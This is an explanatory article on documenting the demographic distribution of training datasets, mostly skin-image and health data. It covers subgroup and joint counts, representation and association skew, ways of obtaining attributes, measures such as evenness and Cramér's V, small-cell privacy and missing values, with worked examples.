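# Recording the Demographic Distribution of Training Datasets, and How Skewed Data Biases Models

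## What is a dataset's demographic distribution, and how does it differ from a description?

The demographic distribution of a dataset is the number and share of its records that belong to each group of people, including records whose group is unknown. It matters in machine learning because the people in a model's training data usually differ from its users in their mix of ages, sexes, ethnicities or skin tones. The model may then work well for groups with many examples and badly for others. How often this happens and how much of it comes from the data are disputed empirical questions.

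Training data are the examples from which a model learns. In a collection of skin photographs, each example pairs an image with a label, "cancer" or "no cancer", which the model learns to predict. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model can then take a new photograph and return a score for how likely cancer is. Developers keep part of the data out of training and use it as a test set to measure how good the scores are. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) distinguishes the population on which developers build and test a model from the population on which people later use it, and points out that the two may not be alike.

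A demographic attribute is a characteristic that sorts people into groups, such as age or skin tone. A subgroup consists of people who share one value of an attribute, or a combination of values, such as women over 70. Suppose a test set holds 900 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people, and one in ten people in each group has skin cancer. The model misses 9 of the 90 cancers in light skin and 4 of the 10 in dark skin. Its error rate on cancers is 10% for light skin and 40% for dark skin, a performance gap of 30 percentage points. Its overall error rate on cancers is 13%, which barely reflects this gap.

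Error rates depend on where a clinic draws the line between a "cancer" score and a "no cancer" score. Researchers therefore often report AUC (area under the curve), which needs no such line. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random person with cancer higher than a random person without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 10 dark-skinned people with cancer and the 90 without form 900 pairs, and if the model ranks 702 of them correctly, the AUC for that subgroup is 0.78. The light-skinned people form 72,900 pairs, and ranking 67,797 of them correctly would give an AUC of 0.93. If the model scored every dark-skinned person too low by the same amount, their AUC would not change, but more of their cancers would fall below the line.

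### From a description to counts

A dataset's demographic distribution gives the count for every subgroup. A demographic description states in words or averages who is in the dataset, such as "10,000 skin images from adults of both sexes and all skin tones". That description would still be true if the dataset included only one dark-skinned woman.

Published descriptions of a dataset's demographics are often vague. *Enhanced skin cancer diagnosis*, which presents a system for sorting skin lesions, describes the 10,015 images in HAM10000, a widely used collection, as coming from diverse populations. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, trace the same collection to two universities, in Vienna and Queensland. *DVFNet*, which presents a similar system, is more specific about its 25,331 images, reporting that 46% come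 from female patients and 54% from male, with ages from 5 to 85. But a single five-year-old is enough to set the lower end of that range, and the description doesn't mention skin tone. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, point out that a sample can match a population's average, minimum and maximum and still have a different distribution.

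With counts, a reader can see which subgroups are too small to learn from or to test on. Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu (2026), in *LesionTABE*, publish theirs by diagnosis and by Fitzpatrick type, a scale that sorts skin into six types from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). These are their malignant images:

| Dataset and use | I | II | III | IV | V | VI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
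| Fitzpatrick17k, for training and internal tests | 453 | 742 | 456 | 301 | 146 | 60 | 2,158 |
| PAD-UFES, for external tests | 120 | 663 | 272 | 29 | 5 | 1 | 1,090 |

The external test set contains 1,090 cancers, but only one is in type VI skin, so a model can only score 0% or 100% on that skin type. Pooling types V and VI gives six cancers, and a model with a true miss rate of 39% on such cancers would still catch all six about one time in twenty. On this test set, Mexia Diaz and colleagues report that their method raises a fairness score, built on the ratio of the lowest to the highest detection rate across skin tones, from 0.42 to 0.56. Because they published the counts, readers can see how few images of dark skin that result is based on.

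The minimum number of records a subgroup needs depends on the task and the model, because developers usually set it by checking at what size a model starts to memorise the subgroup's examples or fails to learn the pattern. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) gives the example of a medical dataset with a threshold of 200 records per subgroup, which a subgroup of 150 fails.

Counts also let readers compare a dataset with its reference population, the people the model's makers intend it to serve. Gröger and colleagues pooled 29 public skin-image datasets containing 1.1 million images. Skin of types V and VI made up 5.8% of the images, against 43.8% of their baseline for dermatology patients worldwide. Children under 18 made up 3.0%, against 31.2%. Among the gaps they ranked most urgent was children's skin diseases on darker skin, a gap that separate totals for age and skin tone would not reveal.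 Both sides of the comparison are partly estimates, though it would take a very large error to close the 38-point gap for skin types V and VI. Fewer than 3% of the images came with a recorded skin type, so a model inferred the rest (a section below covers unknown values), and the baseline combines clinic visits, study cohorts and World Health Organization figures.

The right reference population depends on how the model will be used. *Lesion identification and malignancy prediction from clinical dermatological images* uses a dataset with less than 2% dark skin, and suggests that this may reflect the task, since skin cancer is more common in lighter skin. That is a reasonable defence if the model will only assess lesions that a dermatologist already finds suspicious, but a poor one if an app will use it to sort the public's photos of any skin complaint.

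The same data can therefore suit one use and not another. Suresh and Guttag observe that data representative of Boston may not be representative of Indianapolis, or of Boston thirty years later. PASSION, one of the 29 skin datasets, contains images mostly of eczema, scabies and other common conditions in children from four African countries. It represents the world's skin patients poorly, but it may well be the best of the 29 for a children's clinic in Malawi.

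### Two datasets with the same totals

Counting each attribute on its own can still hide a missing subgroup. Consider two invented datasets of 10,000 people each:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All men | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All dark-skinned people | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Dark-skinned women | 1,000 | 100 |
| Dark-skinned men | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Light-skinned women | 4,000 | 4,900 |
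| Light-skinned men | 4,000 | 3,100 |

The top three rows are the same for A and B, and those totals fit any number of dark-skinned women from 0 to 2,000. Only the joint distribution, which counts combinations of attributes, shows that A has ten times as many dark-skinned women as B.

Real records can also omit how groups overlap. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed a standard set of questions for dataset makers, including one about the distribution of any subpopulations. Its worked example covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 face images from online news. The answer lists 22.5% female subjects and 8.47% Black subjects but gives no combined figures, so the share of Black women could be anything from zero to 8.47%.

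Dividing each group by label makes the numbers smaller again. If 10% of the dark-skinned women in each dataset have the disease, A contains 100 such cases and B contains ten. Developers also have to divide these cases between different uses. Mexia Diaz and colleagues split their main dataset 70:20:10 into images for training, for choosing between versions of the model, and for testing. The same split would leave B with seven cases for training, two for choosing between versions and one for testing. A reader couldn't tell this from "5,000 women" and "2,000 dark-skinned people", which both sound like plenty.

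Pooling datasets does not necessarily fill a gap of this kind. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor (2026) wanted to separate unfamiliar skin tones from unfamiliar diseases as reasons why skin models fail on new patients. One public dataset, DDI, has 656 images in comparable numbers across three bands of skin tone, labelled malignant or benign. Another, SCIN, has 6,517 images of varied skin tones, mostly showing conditions other than tumours, with many different labels. Each dataset provides information about one of the two factors. Kunwor concludes that researchers need a collection that records skin tone and condition jointly under one set of labels to measure how the factors act together.

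However, no one can record a complete joint distribution. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard divided US census records by three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories, which gave 54 subgroups. Adding a yes-or-no label would make 108. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) argues that a sample cannot match its population on every variable and every combination of variables, even in principle. Someone has to decide which attributes and combinations matter for the intended use. The next section covers that choice, along with formats and measures.

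### Representation skew and association skew

A dataset has representation skew when some subgroups have far more records than others, or far more than their share of the reference population. It has association skew when a subgroup appears more often with one label or context than with another, whatever its total count. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) calls these representational and stereotypical bias. The paper studies datasets of facial expressions. A dataset of faces that is 45% white, 45% Black and 10% Indian has representation skew, and one in which women are over-represented among the happy faces has association skew.

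A dataset can have either skew without much of the other. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that show this for some standard research datasets. Adult, a set of US census records that researchers use to practise predicting income, has both skews by sex. Men make up 68% of the people in it, and 31% of the men but only 11% of the women have the high-income label. When the same records are grouped by marital status, the representation skew almost disappears, since 48% of the people are married, but the association skew grows, with the high-income label on 45% of married people and 7% of the rest. Folktables, another set of census records, has a large representation skew by race but a small association skew. It is 89% white, and 57% of the white people and 50% of everyone else have the label "employed".

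A single number will therefore miss some kinds of bias. *Biased Heritage* (2025) reports experiments on deliberately skewed facial-expression datasets, in which changing only the number of people in each group did not change the measures of association.

Association skew can also leave a well-represented subgroup with too few examples of a label. If only 1% of the 1,000 dark-skinned women in dataset A carry the disease label, compared with 10% of everyone else, the model has ten cases from that subgroup to learn from, as few as in dataset B. A record that counts people only by sex and skin tone would not show this shortage.

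The counts don't show why an association exists. The disease may be rarer in dark-skinned women, or doctors may have missed nine in ten of their cases, and the label column would look the same either way. Ceccon and colleagues note that underdiagnosis of people with poor access to care is a known problem in medical data. The cause affects what a developer should do next. In a thought experiment by Suresh and Guttag, an engineer improves a smile detector that fails on women by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague tries the same with a model that rates job candidates, but it doesn't improve, because the labels are human ratings that disfavour women and the new examples have the same bias.

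### Two meanings of "representative"

People who ask whether a dataset is representative may mean one of two things. The first is whether it is a miniature of the population, with every subgroup in its true proportion. Chasalow and Levy trace this idea to the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiær, who argued in the 1890s, against some resistance, that a well-designed partial survey could be an "approximate miniature" of a whole country. The second is whether it has coverage, meaning enough records from every relevant subgroup, in whatever proportion that requires. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at a large machine-learning conference in 2021. About 61% of the papers appealed to coverage and 14% to the miniature, and some appealed to both.

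For a small subgroup, the two meanings require different datasets. Dataset B, with its 100 dark-skinned women in 10,000 people, would match the makeup of a population in which they are 1%, but it would include only ten cases of the disease among them. Requiring at least 1,000 records for every subgroup would bring in ten times as many of these women, and the dataset would no longer resemble the population. Suresh and Guttag similarly note that when a group makes up 5% of a population, even a perfect sample will probably produce a less robust model for that group.

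Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared miniature and coverage samples. They repeatedly drew samples of 31,306 people from the census records of 156,532 working Californians and fitted a simple model that predicts income. The miniature samples kept the state's proportions of age, sex and race, while the coverage samples favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics. On other Californians, the miniature model had the lower mean squared error on the logarithm of income (0.79 against 0.83). But the coverage model's predictions depended less on whether a person was white or Native American, scoring 0.16 against 0.24 on a measure where 0 means no dependence. This doesn't show that its predictions were more accurate for Native Americans, who were 0.9% of the Californian records, and equal predictions are a doubtful goal where actual incomes differ. Coverage also did better on a second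 measure, which allows for actual income (0.0010 against 0.0017).

Outside California, the ranking on average error reversed. The coverage model did better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (49 states and Puerto Rico), and by about 4% on average across all 50. A sample that matches California's population is representative only of California. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of skin-cancer models, goes further, arguing that even a perfect sample of one population is no evidence of how a model will perform in another.

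A test set needs to match a population and also cover its subgroups, and these aims can conflict. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) holds that a test set must match the population that will use the system, since otherwise its scores will not predict real performance. But a test set that matches the population may contain only one case from a small subgroup, which is useless for measuring a performance gap. The European Union's aviation safety regulator treats matching and coverage as separate properties, in guidance that *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies to flight data. The regulator expects evidence both that data follow the prescribed distribution and that they cover the pairwise combinations of operating conditions.

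Simple arithmetic can reconcile them for measuring performance, though not for training. Suppose the skin-cancer model from the start of this section, which misses 10% of cancers in light skin and 40% in dark skin, is tested on equal numbers of cancers from each group. It misses 25% overall, which is the wrong figure for a clinic where only one cancer in ten is in dark skin. Weighting the two miss rates by 0.9 and 0.1 gives the correct 13%, and the larger dark-skin sample makes the 40% estimate far more reliable than one based on four misses out of ten. The calculation needs both the test set's counts by subgroup and label and the matching shares in the reference population, and a description doesn't supply either.

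## What goes into the record, and how are people's groups determined?

A count of dark-skinned women depends on who assigned people to that group and what evidence they used. A useful record therefore includes the method of assignment as well as the counts. Researchers have proposed several standard forms for such records, which differ mainly in how much detail about that method they require.

### Datasheets, data statements and Healthsheet

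Gebru and colleagues modelled their datasheets on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A dataset maker who follows the template gives the distribution of any subpopulations and explains how they identified those groups. Other questions cover whether people reported the information themselves, someone observed it, or software inferred it, and whether anyone checked it. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, but they left the choice of subpopulations open and didn't require counts for combinations of subpopulations. They also point out that a datasheet is not proof of a dataset's composition.

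Language datasets involve both the people who spoke or wrote the material and the annotators who labelled it. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a form that describes both groups. For speakers, it covers age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, the number of speakers and any disordered speech. For annotators, it covers the same personal characteristics, plus training in linguistics or another relevant field. Annotators are included because their background affects how they perceive what they label, such as whether a message is an insult. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, present the third version of the form, which is also a planning tool. This version advises dataset makers to consult communities early about suitable categories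 and to state what they don't know.

A completed data statement may describe the groups in a dataset without giving counts. *NatCS* (2023), which presents a set of customer-service conversations, reports "male and female speakers from a variety of age ranges". A vendor hired these speakers for the project, so they could probably have been counted. *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023) gives counts for its annotators, two women and ten men aged 18 to 30, but no demographics for its speakers because the original sources lacked them. *DaN+* (2021), which presents a collection of Danish text, lists the gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status of its social-media authors as unknown, but describes its four annotators. Text from the web usually comes without such details, so these statements can include more information about a few annotators than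 about the thousands of people who wrote the text.

In *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) adapted the datasheet for medical data after interviewing 21 specialists. One interviewee said they had to ask data providers whether "sex" meant sex at birth or the gender a patient identified with. The form requires the dataset's creators to state who assigned people to categories and from what source, such as self-report, an investigator's observation or a health record. It also covers why they collected the information, whether patients consented, and whether anyone can correct an entry later, for example after a change of gender. Of the three public health datasets on which the team tried the form, only MIMIC-III, a hospital dataset, came with its own published statistics.

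### The STANDING Together recommendations

STANDING Together is an international project on health datasets for AI. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project arrived at 29 recommendations using the Delphi method, in which a panel votes on draft items over several rounds and the organisers revise the wording between rounds. The organisers drew up 30 items from a review of existing standards and a survey of experts. 194 people voted in the first online round and 106 in the second. A third round, with 71 people, dealt with a single late addition. An item would be dropped only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and none were.

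In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham for two days, where an item needed 70% of the votes to stay in. They removed three items and added one. The online threshold was so lenient that this much smaller group did all of the cutting, although it could see the online comments. The result is a considered opinion about good practice from data scientists, clinicians, patients and others. The process did not test whether datasets with such records lead to better models.

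Eighteen of the 29 recommendations concern documentation, and three of these concern groups of people. Under item 1.2a, the documentation should summarise which groups are present, explain the choice of groups and categories, and point out any groups known to be missing, with reasons. The reasons matter to later users. For example, a set of children's chest X-rays has no adults because of its purpose, whereas a clinical trial may have few people with impaired mobility because they struggled to reach the appointments.

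Item 1.2b covers how each attribute entered the dataset. Makers should state whether it is available for each person or only in aggregate, and whether anyone coded, condensed, derived or modified it. They should also give the proportion of values recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and explain these values if possible. According to the accompanying text, makers should use self-report wherever possible and keep the original values alongside any modified ones.

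Item 1.2c covers groups at risk of worse health outcomes because of structural or social factors. Makers should include the relevant attributes for each person, or publish them only in aggregate if individual data could identify or endanger people. They should highlight the groups at risk, taking local conditions into account, because some attributes, such as caste, affect health only in some countries.

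The share of unknown, "other" and refused values is the only figure these three items specify. A maker could arguably satisfy item 1.2a with a demographic description. Only readers with access to the individual data could then build the joint distribution, so a good record has to include more than the wording requires.

### Four ways to obtain an attribute

Self-report is usually the best source for identities such as ethnicity and gender. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the US civil liberties organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2024) says experts strongly recommend it. Its main weakness is that many people don't answer, and some communities decline or misreport more often than others, partly because earlier data collection harmed them. Suppose 20% of the people in a dataset are dark-skinned, and half of them answer a question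 about skin tone, compared with 90% of everyone else. Dark-skinned people will then make up only about 12% of the answers. Companies may also recode what people write. LinkedIn warns users in its help text that it may put the answer "Korean" into an "East Asian" category.

A clerk, clinician or annotator can instead judge a person's group by appearance. Bogen cites health-care research in which observers' classifications had error rates of up to 66% when compared with self-reports, and notes that some US agencies no longer accept observed race. Perceived ethnicity can still be the right thing to measure in studies of discrimination, because people who discriminate act on the ethnicity they perceive. Observation may also be the only option for photographs of strangers from the internet, in which case the record should call the attribute "apparent".

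How official records classify people depends on who filled them in. US employers report the make-up of their workforce to a federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Employees can state their own race and sex, but if they decline, the employer records these by observation. The same column therefore mixes self-reports with employers' observations, which readers of a datasheet couldn't tell if it gave the source only as "employee records". Administrative definitions can also be narrower than people's own. Bogen gives the example of disability, where official records may miss people who consider themselves disabled.

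Software can infer a person's demographic attributes from other information. US lenders and health-care providers commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race and ethnicity from a surname and an address. In an example from Bogen, the output for one surname and address is 73% white, 22% Black, 4% Asian or Pacific Islander and 1% Hispanic. Some users keep these probabilities, while others, including Meta, have assigned each person to the top category if it passes a threshold such as 50%. For 1,000 people with this output, the probabilities imply about 730 white and 220 Black people, but the threshold rule records 1,000 white people and no Black people. A record needs to state which approach its makers used. Critics have found that Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding is less accurate for minority groups.

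Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used the FairFace model to profile 20 datasets of facial expressions, most of which had no demographic data for individual images. FairFace was trained on 108,501 photographs that annotators had labelled by apparent race, gender and age, so it reproduces those annotators' judgements and adds errors of its own, particularly for age. The researchers argue that apparent attributes suit their purpose because a model that recognises expressions has only people's appearance as input. That is reasonable for comparing datasets with one another, but it would not support a claim about how many people in them consider themselves Latino.

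Inferring someone's group can misdescribe them, and even a correct guess may disclose what they chose to keep private. Sexual orientation, gender identity and some disabilities are not observable, and disclosure can be dangerous where the law punishes people for them. Bogen considers attempts to guess such characteristics highly problematic, even when well intentioned. For race and ethnicity, one partial safeguard is to release only group totals and never store a guess with a person's name.

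### Categories that fit badly

Racial and ethnic categories differ between countries, as Alderman and colleagues note, and in some places tribe or caste matters more. France rejects official racial categories on principle, which makes it harder to produce any such statistics there. Anyone who pools datasets from several countries therefore has to convert one set of categories into another. If one hospital records Chinese, Filipino and Korean patients separately and another records only "Asian", all of these patients can only be labeled "Asian" in the combined table.

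Small groups are often merged into "other". In a dataset of 10,000 people, an "other" category of 5% could be one group of 500 or ten groups of 50, and a model could fail badly for one of the ten without anyone noticing. Some rules allow small groups to be left out entirely. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, but lets auditors exclude any category with less than 2% of the data. In a dataset of 10,000, they could exclude any group of fewer than 200 people, and the same threshold would let them exclude the 100 dark-skinned women in dataset B above. Merging is sometimes the only way to get a usable statistic, and Bogen points out that it draws at least some attention to groups that would otherwise disappear. These are reasons to merge groups during analysis, but not in the underlying record.

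Some dataset makers remove patients who don't fit the binary gender codes "male" and "female", according to Alderman and colleagues. The resulting table has no unknown values for gender, so it looks more complete than one from a hospital that kept those patients.

Skin tone avoids some of these difficulties because it describes appearance, not identity. Bogen reports that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru chose it for a study of face-analysis software because appearance varies widely within racial categories, which also vary between countries. But dermatologists devised the Fitzpatrick scale to classify how skin burns and tans in sunlight. A photograph doesn't show this, so an annotator who assigns a Fitzpatrick type to an image is estimating colour. The newer Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten tones and is meant for judging appearance.

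Annotators agree fairly well on both scales, with some systematic differences. *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) compared Fitzpatrick ratings of 460 images of skin conditions. Three dermatologists agreed with crowd workers about as well as they agreed with each other. A formula that calculates skin type from pixel colour matched the dermatologists significantly less well. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) found that trained annotators could match an expert on the Monk scale even in difficult conditions, but that annotators from different parts of the world gave systematically different ratings. A record should therefore include the scale used, how many people rated each image and where they were from.

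### Measuring the skew

Several measures condense a table of counts into one number. For example, an invented dataset contains one skin photograph of each of 10,000 adults. Annotators classed 7,200 people as having lighter skin and 800 as having darker skin, and the skin tone of the other 2,000 is unknown. In the reference population, 20% of people have darker skin.

The representation ratio is a group's share of the dataset divided by its share of the reference population. Here it is 8% divided by 20%, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 would mean the two shares are equal. Leaving out people whose skin tone is unknown would raise the group's share of the dataset to 10% and the ratio to 0.5, so whoever compiles the record has to state which version they used.

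The ratio also depends heavily on the reference population. If the model were only for patients with suspected cancer, and 5% of them had darker skin, the same 800 people would give a ratio of 1.6. *Demographic Benchmarking* (Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez, 2025) proposes starting with everyone the model might affect, such as the active workforce for a hiring system. Once the system is in use, its operators compare that benchmark with the people it is actually used on.

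Shannon evenness measures how equally a dataset divides among the groups it contains. Its numerator is the entropy H, which is found by multiplying each group's share p by the natural logarithm of p, adding up the results and reversing the sign. The denominator is the highest value H could take, the logarithm of the number of groups. The 8,000 people with a known skin tone split 90/10, which gives:

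H = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.325

Evenness = 0.325 / ln 2 = 0.325 / 0.693 ≈ 0.47

A score of 1 would mean the groups were equal in size. Evenness is easy to calculate because it needs no reference population, but this also limits it. A dataset that exactly matched a population with a 10% minority would also score 0.47. Evenness also ignores absent groups, so a dataset with equal numbers of white and Black people and nobody else scores 1. Raising e to the power of H gives a related measure, the effective number of groups. With a 10% minority, it is 1.38, compared with 2 for an equal split.

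Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared such measures on their 20 datasets and found that most ranked the datasets in a similar order. They recommend using an evenness measure together with the effective number of groups or a closely related measure. They found the ratio of the largest group to the smallest less reliable. For example, the JAFFE dataset contains only Japanese women, so women are both its largest and smallest gender group, and the ratio is 1, the score for perfect balance.

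None of these numbers detects association skew, which requires counts by label. Suppose the people with a known skin tone have these labels:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 720 | 6,480 | 7,200 |
| Darker skin | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 736 | 7,264 | 8,000 |

Overall, 9.2% of these people have the cancer label. If the label were unrelated to skin tone, about 73.6 of the 800 darker-skinned people would have it, but only 16 do. Cramér's V summarises such differences for the whole table on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. For each of the four cells, one squares the gap between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The sum of the results, called chi-squared, is 55.2. Dividing it by the 8,000 people and taking the square root gives V = 0.083. For larger tables, one also divides by one less than the number of groups or labels,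 whichever is smaller, before taking the square root.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite thresholds that class any V below 0.1 as a weak association. Yet the cancer label is five times as common in lighter skin (10% against 2%). V is low because the darker-skinned group is small and cancer is uncommon, so most people are in the cells where one would expect them. Ducher's Z, which measures individual cells, clearly shows the shortage of darker-skinned people with the cancer label. When a cell in a table like this one has fewer people than expected, Z is the actual count minus the expected count, divided by the expected count. Here that is (16 − 73.6) / 73.6 = −0.78, where −1 would mean an empty cell. Some of the shortfall may reflect a real difference, since skin cancer is rarer in darker skin.

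The same thing happens in real datasets. None of the 20 datasets had a strong association between demographics and expression by the thresholds for V. But in one of them, FERPlus, no one over 70 had the label "disgust", so Z was −1 for that combination. For the same age group and the label "fear", Z was −0.9.

Measures of similarity to a target population can also hide a group's underrepresentation. *DSAP* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) measures the overlap between two populations by adding up the smaller of the two shares for each group. The 90/10 split has a high overlap with an 80/20 target, 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, even though the darker-skinned group has only half its target share.

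### Small cells and privacy

Detailed counts can reveal facts about individuals. Suppose a published table shows one dark-skinned woman over 90 from a particular clinic and counts her as having cancer. A neighbour who knows she took part can then learn her diagnosis. Counts for larger groups can also reveal a person's diagnosis if everyone in the group has the same label.

Bender and Friedman acknowledge that privacy may rule out some details, especially for small groups. They suggest asking people for permission to publish, and giving ranges where exact values would reveal too much. To address privacy, the STANDING Together recommendations advise publishing aggregates instead of individual records. This removes the most direct risk, but an aggregate of one person still discloses that person's information, so dataset makers also need to set a minimum number of people for each published figure.

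Another method is to add random noise to the counts before publishing them. Bogen warns that this makes small groups harder to measure. Adding or subtracting up to five people hardly changes a count of 3,700, but it could turn a count of 7 into 2 or 12.

A range such as "under 10" seems a better compromise for most records. It hides the exact number, but readers can still see that there are too few cases to test a model on. Auditors who need exact figures can use the full table under a confidentiality agreement.

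### A filled-in record

The record below is for the invented skin dataset.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Skin photographs, version 2; 10,000 adults, one image each, from two hospitals, 2022–2025 |
| Date of count | 3 March 2026 |
| Intended use | Sorting referrals to skin clinics in the same region |
| Reference population | Adults referred to those clinics in 2025: 20% darker skin, 51% women; from a clinic survey that used the same skin-tone scale |
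| Source of sex | Hospital registration, which allowed only "female" or "male"; 150 people have neither code; patients can ask for corrections, which appear in the next version |
| Source of skin tone | Monk scale; two trained local annotators rated each photograph; tones 1–5 grouped as lighter and 6–10 as darker; original ratings kept |
| Unknown skin tone | 2,000 people: 1,700 photographs too poorly lit to rate, 300 patients refused |
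| Groups known to be missing | Under-18s, by design; people unable to travel to either hospital |
| Source of labels | Biopsy for every cancer; one of five dermatologists for the rest |
| Measures for skin tone | Representation ratio 0.4 (unknowns included in the total); evenness 0.47, Cramér's V 0.083 and Ducher's Z −0.78 for darker skin with cancer (unknowns excluded) |

The joint table counts people by skin tone, sex and label:

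| Skin tone | Sex | People | Share | With cancer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | Women | 3,700 | 37.0% | 350 |
| Lighter | Men | 3,400 | 34.0% | 360 |
| Lighter | Unknown | 100 | 1.0% | 10 |
| Darker | Women | 300 | 3.0% | under 10 |
| Darker | Men | 490 | 4.9% | under 10 |
| Darker | Unknown | 10 | 0.1% | under 10 |
| Unknown | Women | 1,000 | 10.0% | 90 |
| Unknown | Men | 960 | 9.6% | 100 |
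| Unknown | Unknown | 40 | 0.4% | 10 |
| All | All | 10,000 | 100% | 936 |

The table counts people rather than images because a few people can account for many images. MUG, one of the facial-expression datasets that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues examined, has 70,654 images of 52 people. A subgroup with thousands of images in such a dataset might consist of two or three people.

The table deliberately omits the number of cancers for each sex. If it gave a total of 447 for women, a reader could subtract the 350 and the 90 and find that exactly seven darker-skinned women had cancer. Makers who hide small cells have to check that readers can't work them out from the totals.

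Age is also missing from the joint table. Adding three age bands and an "unknown" category would turn its nine cells into 36, and many more of the cancer counts would fall below ten. The makers could instead publish a separate table of age by skin tone, but it would not show the full joint distribution.

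## Why should unknown values be treated as a risk?

In the filled-in record above, the skin tone of 2,000 people is unknown. A model trained on their photographs learns from them whether or not anyone recorded their skin tone, so leaving them out of the calculations is not a neutral choice.

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 records has 7,000 people in group A, 1,000 in group B and 2,000 whose group is unknown. The true share of group B could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the unknowns belong to it, to 30%, if all of them do. The counts alone can't narrow that range. Dropping the unknowns gives 1,000 out of 8,000, or 12.5%, which looks exact but is right only if one in eight of the unknowns belongs to B.

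Unknown values can also hide the fact that a group is missing. Suppose the model's users will include a third group, C, and none of the known records belong to it. The dataset could contain 2,000 people from C or nobody at all, and a developer deciding whether to collect more data can't tell which.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing values by what makes a blank more likely. Values are missing completely at random if every record has the same chance of a blank, as when a clerk loses a random box of forms. Values are missing at random, a weaker condition, if the chance of a blank doesn't depend on the missing value among people with the same recorded information, such as the same hospital. Values are missing not at random if the chance still depends on the missing value among those people, for example because people in one group refuse to answer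 more often than similar people in another.

Suppose the 10,000 records came from two hospitals:

| | Group A | Group B | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 4,750 | 250 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Hospital 2 | 2,250 | 750 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Both | 7,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Group B makes up 5% of the known patients at the first hospital and 25% at the second. If the second hospital lost its 2,000 values regardless of group, the values are missing at random, and about 500 of those patients belong to B. B's true share is then 15%. Its share of the known values, 12.5%, would be right only if the values were missing completely at random, which is hard to believe when they are all from one hospital. If patients in B were also more likely to refuse to give their group, even 15% is too low. The table would look the same whether or not they were, so a reader needs evidence from outside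 the dataset to know which is true.

Some values are missing for technical reasons. Banschbach, Singleton and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data*, examined a US registry of children with arthritis. Race was missing for 29% of the 2,359 patients at six centres, but the figure ranged from 0.5% at one centre to 99% at another, where the automatic transfer from health records had left out race and ethnicity. *Race and Ethnicity and Prehospital Use of Opioid or Ketamine Analgesia* reports that race was missing from US ambulance records for 48.7% of patients in New England and 4.1% in the region that includes Texas. Analysts can allow for differences between centres or regions because they know where each record came from.

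Even so, people with missing values may differ from those whose values were recorded. Staff at the arthritis centres recovered most of the missing values from patients' health records. Hispanic patients made up 15% of those with recovered ethnicity, compared with 10% of those whose ethnicity was known from the start. For patients of "other" races, the figures were 13% and 8.4%. About 16% of the patient entries with missing race turned out to be duplicates.

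*Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, linked the health records of 5.86 million US primary-care patients to their census answers. Race and ethnicity were missing from the health records of 19.3% of patients overall. The rates by group, which could not be calculated without the census answers, were 17.7% for White patients, 35.2% for Asian patients and 39.1% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Asian patients were 3.2% of the whole set but only 2.6% of those whose health records listed race and ethnicity, so dropping the unknowns would understate their share by about a fifth.

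The census is not a perfect reference either, since 5.1% of people who answered two census surveys within a few years gave answers that put them in a different group each time. The pattern also doesn't prove that the values are missing not at random. Ouyang and colleagues found more missing values at practices with more non-White patients, so part of the difference may come from how those practices keep records.

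Missing values can depend on health as well. *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* found an ethnicity for 83.3% of people in England's primary-care records, and for 93.9% after adding hospital records. People with no recorded ethnicity were younger, were more often male and had fewer illnesses, perhaps because healthy people see doctors less, so have fewer chances to be asked. Dropping them from the data would make every ethnic group look sicker than it is.

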